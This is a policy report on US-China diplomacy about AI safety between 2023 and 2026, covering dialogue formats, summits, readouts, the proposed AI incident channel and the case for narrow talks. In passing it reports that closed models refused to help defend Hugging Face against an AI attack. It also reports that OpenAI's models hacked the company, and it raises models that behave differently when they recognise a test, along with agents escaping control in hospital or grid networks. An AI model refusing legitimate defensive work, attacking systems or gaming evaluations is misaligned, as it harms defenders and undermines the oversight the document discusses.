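# Diplomatic talks on AI safety among the major powers and the institutions they need

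## What a diplomatic dialogue on AI safety is

On 25 and 26 September 2026 the United States and China announced a standing dialogue on artificial intelligence and a direct channel for warnings about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would then have to tell the other.

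Diplomatic dialogues on AI safety are meetings, usually repeated, at which governments or people with access to them discuss how advanced AI could cause serious harm and what might prevent it. Some lead to agreements, though many are not meant to. People who disagree about whether such talks are worth holding are often thinking of different things, because "AI safety" covers several agendas and "talks" can mean anything from comparing test methods to negotiating an arms control treaty.

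### Three agendas under one name

In diplomacy, AI safety mostly means preventing serious harm from advanced AI, whether through misuse, accident or systems that escape human control. The term is also used more broadly. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the G7 leaders' commitments on safety by design at their June 2026 summit concerned children who talk to chatbots. Talks between the United States and China deal mainly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

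One agenda covers loss of control and accidents, where nobody intends the harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that closed American models had refused to help with the defence, so his team used an open Chinese one. The agenda also covers more ordinary failures, and *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) lists defective code and mistaken recommendations that could damage critical infrastructure. Officials can compare ways of testing and containing models without accusing each other.

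Misuse by third parties is a separate problem, in which a criminal or terrorist group uses a model to, for instance, break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to begin technical exchange, since neither government wants such capabilities to spread. Cyber attacks are more awkward to discuss, because talking about how a gang might use AI against a power grid also means talking about how a state might. Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure already make the subject sensitive in Washington.

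Talks on military use concern what the states themselves do with AI. They need defence officials, who may have little to do with testing commercial models. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, after President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

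A single event can fall under any of these headings. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital network in Shanghai. Chinese officials may not know at first whether an American company has lost control of it, a gang has rented it, or the US military has sent it, and the right response differs in each case. That uncertainty is much of the reason for wanting an incident channel.

### From talking to binding promises

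A dialogue commits the parties to meet and exchange views. In the US-China Climate Change Working Group, set up in 2013, for example, officials met regularly to discuss practical subjects such as heavy vehicles and electricity grids. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seems to have viewed the first official AI talks, in 2024, similarly, as one pillar of the wider relationship, while the American side saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Each side in a dialogue must provide staff, time and some information it is willing to share, but neither has to change what it does.

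MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI talks to stay at this level for now. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Under this approach, each government adopts a safety measure because it finds the measure sensible, without making its conduct depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander contrast this with the position of Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who has argued for agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. Such agreements require negotiation, in which each side gives something up and wants proof that the other has done so.

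A confidence-building measure is a limited step, such as advance notice or a hotline, that reduces misreading between rivals without limiting their forces. The hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, did not require either to give up missiles. The requirements for such a measure are mostly practical: staff at both ends at all hours, a way to get a message quickly to someone who can act on it, and enough candour that the other side believes what it reads. The AI incident channel is one such measure and does not need a treaty. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit closed without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met.

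In a non-binding commitment, a government states publicly what it will or will not do and accepts some embarrassment if it breaks its word. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping declared that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The declaration provided for no inspections or penalties. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is the AI counterpart. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the two sides negotiated when and where to announce it, but each had its own reasons for following the policy.

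Treaties require much more. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union had to destroy a whole class of ground-launched missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. A treaty creates legal duties, so the parties need approval at home (in the United States, usually by two-thirds of the Senate) and definitions exact enough to show a breach. Arms control treaties, at least, also need some form of verification, a way to check compliance without relying on a party's word. The United States and China have no such treaty on AI.

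### Tracks 1, 1.5 and 2

Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. The U.S. State Department's *Formal diplomacy* defines Track 1 as government-to-government diplomacy through formal channels. Delegates speak for their governments and can make promises, but only within their instructions and as far as other ministries will cooperate. The second limit matters a good deal for AI. Asia Society observes that China's foreign ministry can represent the country abroad but lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the agencies that run AI policy at home.

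In Track 1.5 talks, officials take part in an unofficial capacity alongside outside experts, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*. An official can try out an idea there without making it the government's position, but can promise no more than to take the idea back to that government.

Track 2 dialogue, in the strict sense, excludes serving officials. The participants are scientists, scholars and former officials who speak for themselves. *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy*, from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), includes a definition by William Perry, a former US defence secretary, who described it as dialogue that fills gaps in official dialogue. One AI example brings together the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). CISS's *Development,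 Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) dates their work together to October 2019. Participants can publish a joint text or recommend a policy, but they cannot bind a state. Officials may still take up their work. The talks behind the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began on Track 2 and finished on Track 1, the official level.

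The borders are blurred in practice. *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* describes participants ranging from complete outsiders to people very close to their governments, and even officials acting in a private capacity. China has many people who are close to the government but outside it. Its foreign ministry relies heavily on outside institutes, including one at Tsinghua whose honorary dean, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister. A foreign visitor to such an institute may hear something close to the official view but cannot hold anyone to it.

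### The participants

Most of the companies that build the leading models are based in the United States. Before the September talks, Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Bessent leads the US side. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent has said that the two countries will keep competing over AI but must work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings.

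China is the other leading developer, and most of its models are open, so anyone can download and modify them. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade negotiations with the United States, met Bessent in New York in September. China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion there as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China is also setting up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

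The European Union brings a large market and binding rules for that market in the AI Act, although in 2026 it postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The European Commission can speak about those rules, but the member states control their own armed forces and much of their foreign policy. France in particular has used summits to bring company heads together with national leaders.

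Britain, which is outside the EU, hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023. It also set up an early government institute for testing advanced models, now called the AI Security Institute, so it has technical knowledge to offer.

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are not parties to treaties or official dialogues, but they increasingly appear alongside the parties. For example, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council two days before the September summit ended.

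Governments depend on these companies because private firms, not state laboratories, developed frontier AI. The people who know how a new model behaves work in small teams inside the firms. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the US government's deepest expertise in testing such models, but it gets access through voluntary arrangements and cannot block a release. An executive order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of government access before release, but this is also voluntary. Since April 2024, the US nuclear security agency and national laboratories have run classified tests on Anthropic's models to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon, and even these tests depend on the company's cooperation.

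An incident channel would depend even more on the firms. A firm that loses control of a model will probably know before its government does, so Washington could warn Beijing only after the firm had warned Washington. The firms also have their own interests. Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the testing and verification regime that OpenAI and Anthropic favour.

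### What governments need before they talk

Institutional prerequisites are the offices, people, rules and agreed definitions that governments need before talks can yield anything usable. Five kinds matter most here:

- A political mandate. Officials need to know that their leaders want the talks and will stand behind the outcome. In September 2026 the signals from Washington were mixed: Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, in the same week that Bessent's proposal for an incident channel became public.
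- A responsible office, with the authority to receive a warning, consult other agencies and reply. Asia Society finds that many agencies in both countries hold part of the job and none holds all of it.
- Technical expertise. Accounts of the first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, disagree about who had it. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials; Asia Society describes generalists from diplomatic and White House channels. Both blame the choice of people for part of what went wrong.
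- Shared definitions. The consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to start with basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. They do not even share a name for their dialogue. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and Beijing the China-US AI Dialogue, as the two official texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show.
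- Rules on what officials may disclose. The June 2026 order makes secret the benchmark that decides which American models need special attention for their cyber abilities. Without clearance to discuss it, an American delegate could not tell a Chinese one where the line lies.

### Main events, 2023 to November 2026

The official US-China track goes back to November 2023, when the two governments recognised the need for formal talks on AI, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The table lists it alongside the summits, the UN's work and other government steps.

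| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | China publishes its Global AI Governance Initiative. |
| November 2023 | The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. |
| November 2023 | The United States and China recognise the need for formal talks on AI. |
| May 2024 | US and Chinese officials hold their first intergovernmental AI dialogue, in Geneva. |
| May 2024 | South Korea and the UK host the AI Seoul Summit. |
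| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force. |
| September 2024 | UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact. |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. |
| November 2024 | Governments launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, without China. |
| February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris. |
| July 2025 | China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization. |
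| August 2025 | The UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI. |
| February 2026 | India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start an intergovernmental AI dialogue. |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs the executive order on voluntary government access to frontier models. |
| 15–17 June 2026 | G7 leaders meet AI company executives at Évian, France. |
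| 6–7 July 2026 | The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance holds its first session, in Geneva. |
| July 2026 | Twenty-nine countries sign the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. |
| September 2026 | Bessent and He Lifeng discuss AI in New York. |
| 23 September 2026 | The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic address the UN Security Council. |
| 25–26 September 2026 | The United States and China announce their AI dialogue and incident channel. |
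| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen. |

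## What Washington and Beijing have discussed, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had called for such talks when they met in Woodside, California, the previous November. The next announced round took place more than two years later, under a different American president and between different ministries.

### Geneva, May 2024

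Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. These agencies help run China's AI policy, but Yang had no authority over them. That may partly explain why later accounts disagree about how much expertise was in the room.

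American officials told reporters beforehand that they did not expect a joint statement and that US restrictions on technology were not up for negotiation. Each side was to describe how it saw the risks and what it was doing about them at home.

Each government then published a readout, its own account of the meeting, and both called the talks constructive. The White House reported that its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry reported that its delegation had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector, and repeated China's view that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Neither government announced a date for a second meeting.

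China and the United States co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the UN in 2024. The American resolution, in March, was on safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one, in July, was on helping developing countries build AI capacity. In Beijing that August, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed a second round of bilateral talks, but the two sides never held it.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

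Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Both governments' readouts included a commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons and a line about developing military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022, so China's was the new one.

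The commitment covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. It does not cover the early-warning and intelligence systems that would inform that decision, or any conventional weapons. Neither government defined "human control" or offered the other a way to check compliance. The commitment also required little change from either side, since neither had announced any plan to hand the decision to a machine. It is valuable mostly because both governments published the same undertaking, which makes it harder for either to deny later.

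### The gap in 2025

Official AI talks lapsed after Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the two governments spent most of the year on tariffs and rare earths. Bessent and He Lifeng met for trade talks in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur, and AI later returned to the agenda through the channel these meetings established.

Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments, including ones on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American semiconductor companies. The Chinese readout named AI, telecoms fraud and infectious disease among the areas with good prospects for cooperation, but neither side announced AI talks.

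### Beijing, May 2026

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first trip to China by a US president in nine years. On the second day, Bessent told CNBC that the delegations were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the two sides were going to set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting these models. Bessent also said that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI.

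No such protocol had appeared by September. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) describes a discussion of shared safety standards that ended with nothing signed. After the visit, however, China announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Both accounts can be true, because an agreement to hold talks needs no signature, but Bessent had described something more definite.

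Specialists disagreed about the result. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum run from Stanford, described the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful and credited the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. The visit did at least give officials a date to work towards, because the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) included an invitation for Xi to come to Washington in the autumn.

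By July an outline of the agenda had leaked. Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda for Xi's visit. It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators commonly said Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Bessent had said the reverse in May. Each public was hearing that the other country had asked for talks out of weakness, which made the talks easier to defend at home but didn't help explain their purpose.

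### Manhattan, 20–21 September 2026

Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang on Sunday 20 September at the headquarters of JPMorgan, which had lent the space because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of midtown Manhattan. Working-level teams continued the talks into Monday.

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported that the Americans would raise AI-directed cyber attacks and the misuse of AI agents, and would ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a way to communicate, well short of a treaty, and told reporters that more openness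 between the two leading AI powers was very important. Greer said that export controls on chips were not part of the talks.

The Chinese side said very little. Li told reporters that the talks had been "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. Xinhua's official account, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on the subject, reporting that the two teams also discussed AI-related issues. It does not mention Bessent's proposal. Stanciuc noted that, as of that Monday, Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal, and that the two sides had agreed to meet again about AI but had not set a date, place or format.

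Three days later a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, He Yadong, told reporters that the two countries had held their "first dialogue on AI" under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. "First" is accurate for that mechanism because the earlier Geneva talks went through the foreign ministry, the State Department and the National Security Council. The New York meeting was the eighth round of trade consultations and, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) shows, the first to include AI.

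In the new channel, a vice premier and a treasury secretary can get a decision from their presidents far more easily than the officials who met in Geneva could. But the published accounts of the New York talks name only finance and trade officials and give no evidence that anyone who tests models took part. AI is also now discussed alongside tariffs, farm purchases and rare earths.

### The Washington summit and its two texts

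Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. According to the Chinese readout, as reported in *'Always under human control'* (Stan 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology. The Straits Times reported that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China was not asking for restraint on development either, and shortly before the summit it had dismissed as fearmongering a proposal from within the AI industry to slow down.

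The White House published a fact sheet on the outcome late on Friday 25 September. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, followed on Saturday with a dispatch of a few sentences, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American wording below comes from *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and from Berkowitz.

| Point | White House fact sheet | Xinhua dispatch |
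|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" or SI, a term the White House says both leaders agreed to use | AI throughout |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two countries "agreed to establish" it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
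| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| What counts as an incident | No definition | No definition |

The texts match in substance, and China evidently accepted the idea of an incident channel within a week of hearing it in New York. The differences are small, but some could matter in practice.

Trump uses "super intelligence" (SI) as a new name for AI in general, while researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than any human. If an ordinary coding agent ran out of control in a power company's network, a Chinese official reading the Xinhua text could easily call it an AI-related incident. An American official would have to know that "SI" is meant in Trump's broader sense to classify it the same way. The White House says the leaders agreed on the term, but Xinhua neither used it nor mentioned any such agreement.

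The dates differ as well. The American side set a deadline, which a meeting in October would have met, while the Chinese text gives a specific month. Both governments referred to a "next" meeting, so they presumably counted New York as the first.

The two governments then described the deal differently. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but would not let it "drift toward global governance". Two days after the announcement, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The United States wanted to keep the dialogue small, while China presented it as being about developing AI as much as containing its dangers.

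### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue's purpose in a speech, mostly about trade, to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology.

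This agenda was more technical than anything in the September texts. The talks had moved slowly since May, when Bessent said that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices. Six months later he still only expected an exchange of best practices, and the subject had changed from keeping models away from criminals to testing them before release.

The incident channel had also not yet been set up. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), summarizing the text that the Treasury released, describes a direct line for either nation to promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models". Read literally, this November wording covers only the reporting nation's own models. That is narrower than Bessent's proposal in New York, which called for notice of any AI incident that amounted to a national security event, and narrower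 than the September texts, which set no limit. Under the November wording, the United States would warn China about an American model that had escaped control, but it's unclear whether China would use the line to report that someone was attacking Chinese hospitals with an American model.

All of this was one government's account of what both governments expected. Bessent himself told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

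### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Their public positions had barely changed. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told the APEC leaders' meeting he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called on the two countries to deal with AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Trump nevertheless said he and Xi wanted to work together on safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). Trump's two statements are consistent if he objects to rules made by international bodies but not to a private arrangement with China.

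What they agreed is less clear. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" but does not list them. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and shared a strong interest in it, but he did not define it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to map out an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

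Bessent made the most specific claim, about human involvement in military decisions, in a CNBC interview the next day. He counted the understanding among the trip's main achievements, but spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at others of "major military actions" and of launching a "major military operation". If the understanding covers any decision, it would rule out a ship's defences firing on an incoming missile without a person's approval. If it covers only major operations, both armed forces could automate a great deal below that level. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement, because an officer who approves a plan in the morning has in some sense been involved in whatever the machines do that afternoon.

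*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. So far, the evidence for a joint commitment on military decisions is a description of a private meeting by one American official, Bessent. His account may still be accurate, since Xi has often said that AI should stay under human control, and both men could easily have endorsed a general remark to that effect.

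On the day of the meeting, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a three-way declaration in Shenzhen, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points cover UN reform, oil products, the immunity of state officials and nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, the three leaders repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration contains nothing on AI, though the leaders could have used it to restate the Lima commitment in writing and bring Russia into it.

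### The missing November round and the Miami meeting

Both September texts had promised another exchange by the end of November. Bessent had said before the Shenzhen meeting that it would advance the dialogue, so he may have regarded it as the promised exchange. Alternatively, officials may have met quietly alongside the presidents. Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that it was unclear whether they had, according to News Made Clear's *Xi hosts Trump and Putin in Shenzhen as US-China trade disputes persist* (2026). By early December, no announcement, delegation list or agenda for a separate November round had surfaced.

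This is a poor start for a dialogue whose stated purpose is to prevent misunderstanding. Governments have good reasons to keep the content of such talks private, but they rarely need to hide that a scheduled meeting took place. When Chinese and American officials met in Geneva in 2024, both sides confirmed it and issued readouts, even though they had little to report.

As of 5 December, the next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which the United States is hosting. Plans for Trump and Xi to meet there go back months. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that Washington had stripped down the G20's own agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for the two presidents. Trump told Fox News in early December that he expected to see Xi there, according to *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20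 в Майами* (2026), from the Russian news site Life.ru. If AI comes up, it will probably be between the two leaders, because the United States has asked the G20 as a body not to govern AI.

### Said, written and operating

Both governments have put three results in writing: the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons, the agreement to hold a dialogue, and the agreement to open an incident channel. Only the Lima commitment concerns what either government may do with AI.

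A longer list, based on officials' statements, includes the best-practice protocol that Bessent announced in May, the exchange of testing methods he expected in November, the "minimum guardrails" from Shenzhen, and the understanding on military decisions. Some of these may be further along than the public record shows. Bessent is the source for most of them, and China has not published a matching account of any.

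Officials have met in Geneva and New York to discuss AI, and the presidents have raised it with each other repeatedly, but there is no public evidence that the incident channel works. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

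The trade side of the same negotiations is much easier to check. Greer said in September that the Board of Trade, which the two sides had agreed to in principle only in May, was operational. China had promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year, and by 22 October the US Department of Agriculture had reported orders of 15.1 million tonnes for the 2026–27 marketing year. The periods do not line up exactly, so the two sides could disagree about whether China is on track, but they can both refer to a published figure.

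## The case for narrow official talks now

Two years of official contact have produced little that anyone can check. Supporters of narrow talks accept this because their aims are modest. They want American and Chinese officials to meet regularly about a few dangers both countries face, without waiting for trust or a treaty. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) applies his idea of parallel action to the new dialogue and treats any binding agreement as a bonus.

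The argument depends on four claims. Some harms would hit both countries whoever caused them. Each government may misread the other's accidents or intentions. Talks have little downside. And in China, officials and experts need approval from top leaders before they can engage.

### Dangers that cross the border

A shared danger gives two countries a reason to talk only if each one's actions affect the other's risk. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, described such a link between the United States and China in an interview before Trump's May visit to Beijing, published as Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*. He warned of "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for whichever country's models have the fewest restrictions. If every leading American model refuses to help design a pathogen but an equally capable Chinese one agrees, an attacker will use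 the Chinese one, and the American safeguards will not have protected people in either country.

This matters more as the two countries' models become more alike. In May, Singer (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the best American models had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and expected Chinese models to catch up soon. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that by October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. Benchmarks are a rough guide to what a model could do in an attack, but the trend fits Singer's forecast.

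Chan proposes common, non-binding guidelines for releasing frontier models. These would probably help less than he suggests, because users can try to strip the safeguards from China's open models. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of open models an unsolved technical problem and want it on the agenda for that reason.

Singer also argues that the two sides are more likely to agree on the dangers now than they were in Geneva in 2024. Since then, Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

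### Misread accidents and misread intentions

In the earlier hospital example, a government did not know who was behind an AI attack. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, fears that a government could also mistake a false warning or an unintended cyber action for deliberate hostility, and would have little time to find out before deciding whether to retaliate.

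*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published in June 2024 by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes a military version of the problem. In its scenario, one of the many autonomous systems that the United States plans to deploy loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. American commanders might badly want to tell the Chinese military that nobody ordered whatever the machine is doing. They already have a telephone link to the Chinese military, and the two governments have a hotline, but the paper recommends a dedicated line because the existing ones fall short in speed and technical expertise. An officer who answers the phone may not know what a model's weights are, or why it matters if a criminal group steals them.

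Governments can also misread each other when nothing has gone wrong. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about the other country's testing will assume it has given up on safety to win. They then have less reason to be careful. Talks could correct that belief if it is false, but they could also confirm it.

### Low cost, and permission from the top

Former US officials argue that the talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). On this view, the United States gains something even if China never changes its behaviour. Some people who want a harder line on technology also support narrow talks. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, who wants tighter export controls to preserve the largest possible American lead, as saying that such controls would not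 rule out cooperation on AI safety.

Advocates reduce the risks of talks by limiting what the talks can do. Sheehan would refuse to trade chips for safety promises and would walk away if Chinese officials wanted nothing else. Even with these limits, Chinese officials can use the talks to study American weaknesses. That risk depends on which technical subjects come up.

The claim about permission comes mainly from Chan, who said in October that an official dialogue matters because it gives a "green light from the top in China", after which people there can start talking. Xiao's account of the obstacles supports him. She writes that experts already discuss many of the technical issues at unofficial meetings and that the main barriers are political. She wants researchers to be able to join such discussions without worrying that it will make later travel or academic exchanges harder. Xi devoted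 one of the four parts of his July speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference to safety, which probably makes it easier for a Chinese official to raise the subject with an American.

Some Chinese experts could evidently meet foreign counterparts without an official dialogue, since the Brookings–Tsinghua talks began almost five years before the first official round. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the talks' survival to mutual interest, despite little mutual trust. Chan's point therefore applies better to serving officials than to well-connected institutes. Even when leaders endorse a dialogue, Asia Society finds that it is hard to turn into a lasting process, because the Chinese bodies with the authority to act lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models.

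### What Chan and Sheehan wanted from November

Chan and Sheehan set out a first agenda on 6 October 2026 in an online Brookings discussion, *How China and the US will regulate AI models for safety* (2026). The fullest published account is in China Daily, a Chinese state-owned newspaper with an interest in showing American experts in favour of dialogue, but what it attributes to them fits their own earlier articles.

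Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which the two governments would exchange limited information about incidents that worried them, some of it already public, and add to it over time. They would not have to begin by negotiating what each must disclose. This is less than he had asked for in May, when he wanted them to share examples of attempted misuse, including the attackers' prompts and apparent aims. Discussing even public information could be useful practice. If officials went through the Hugging Face attack together, for example, each side would find out whether the other would have classed it as an incident, and who would have picked up the phone.

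Sheehan thought the best near-term outcome was something "short of cooperation" but better than "unbridled competition". He suggested technical exchanges on topics such as how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. These exchanges would not require either side to accept limits.

He named two results that would make the November round worthwhile, and Chan endorsed both as feasible. The first was turning the talks into a structured, continuing dialogue. The second was a way for the two governments to communicate about fast-moving AI incidents that cross borders or might. Neither was visibly in place by early December.

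Another speaker, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, has negotiated with China. When asked whether arms control was the right framework at this stage, he said the short answer was no, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines. Paul Triolo favors broader official talks, which he thinks could define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations and military escalation, among other things. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that this is too much for the next phase and that red lines should wait until the two sides have built a minimum of trust.

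### The Chinese case for dialogue

Chinese advocates make an overlapping argument but attach conditions. A newsletter on Chinese AI policy collected many of their views in May 2026, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a return to official AI talks, and in Munich in February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks, both months before the presidents reached any agreement. Just before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off" and engage in a "race to the top" on safety.

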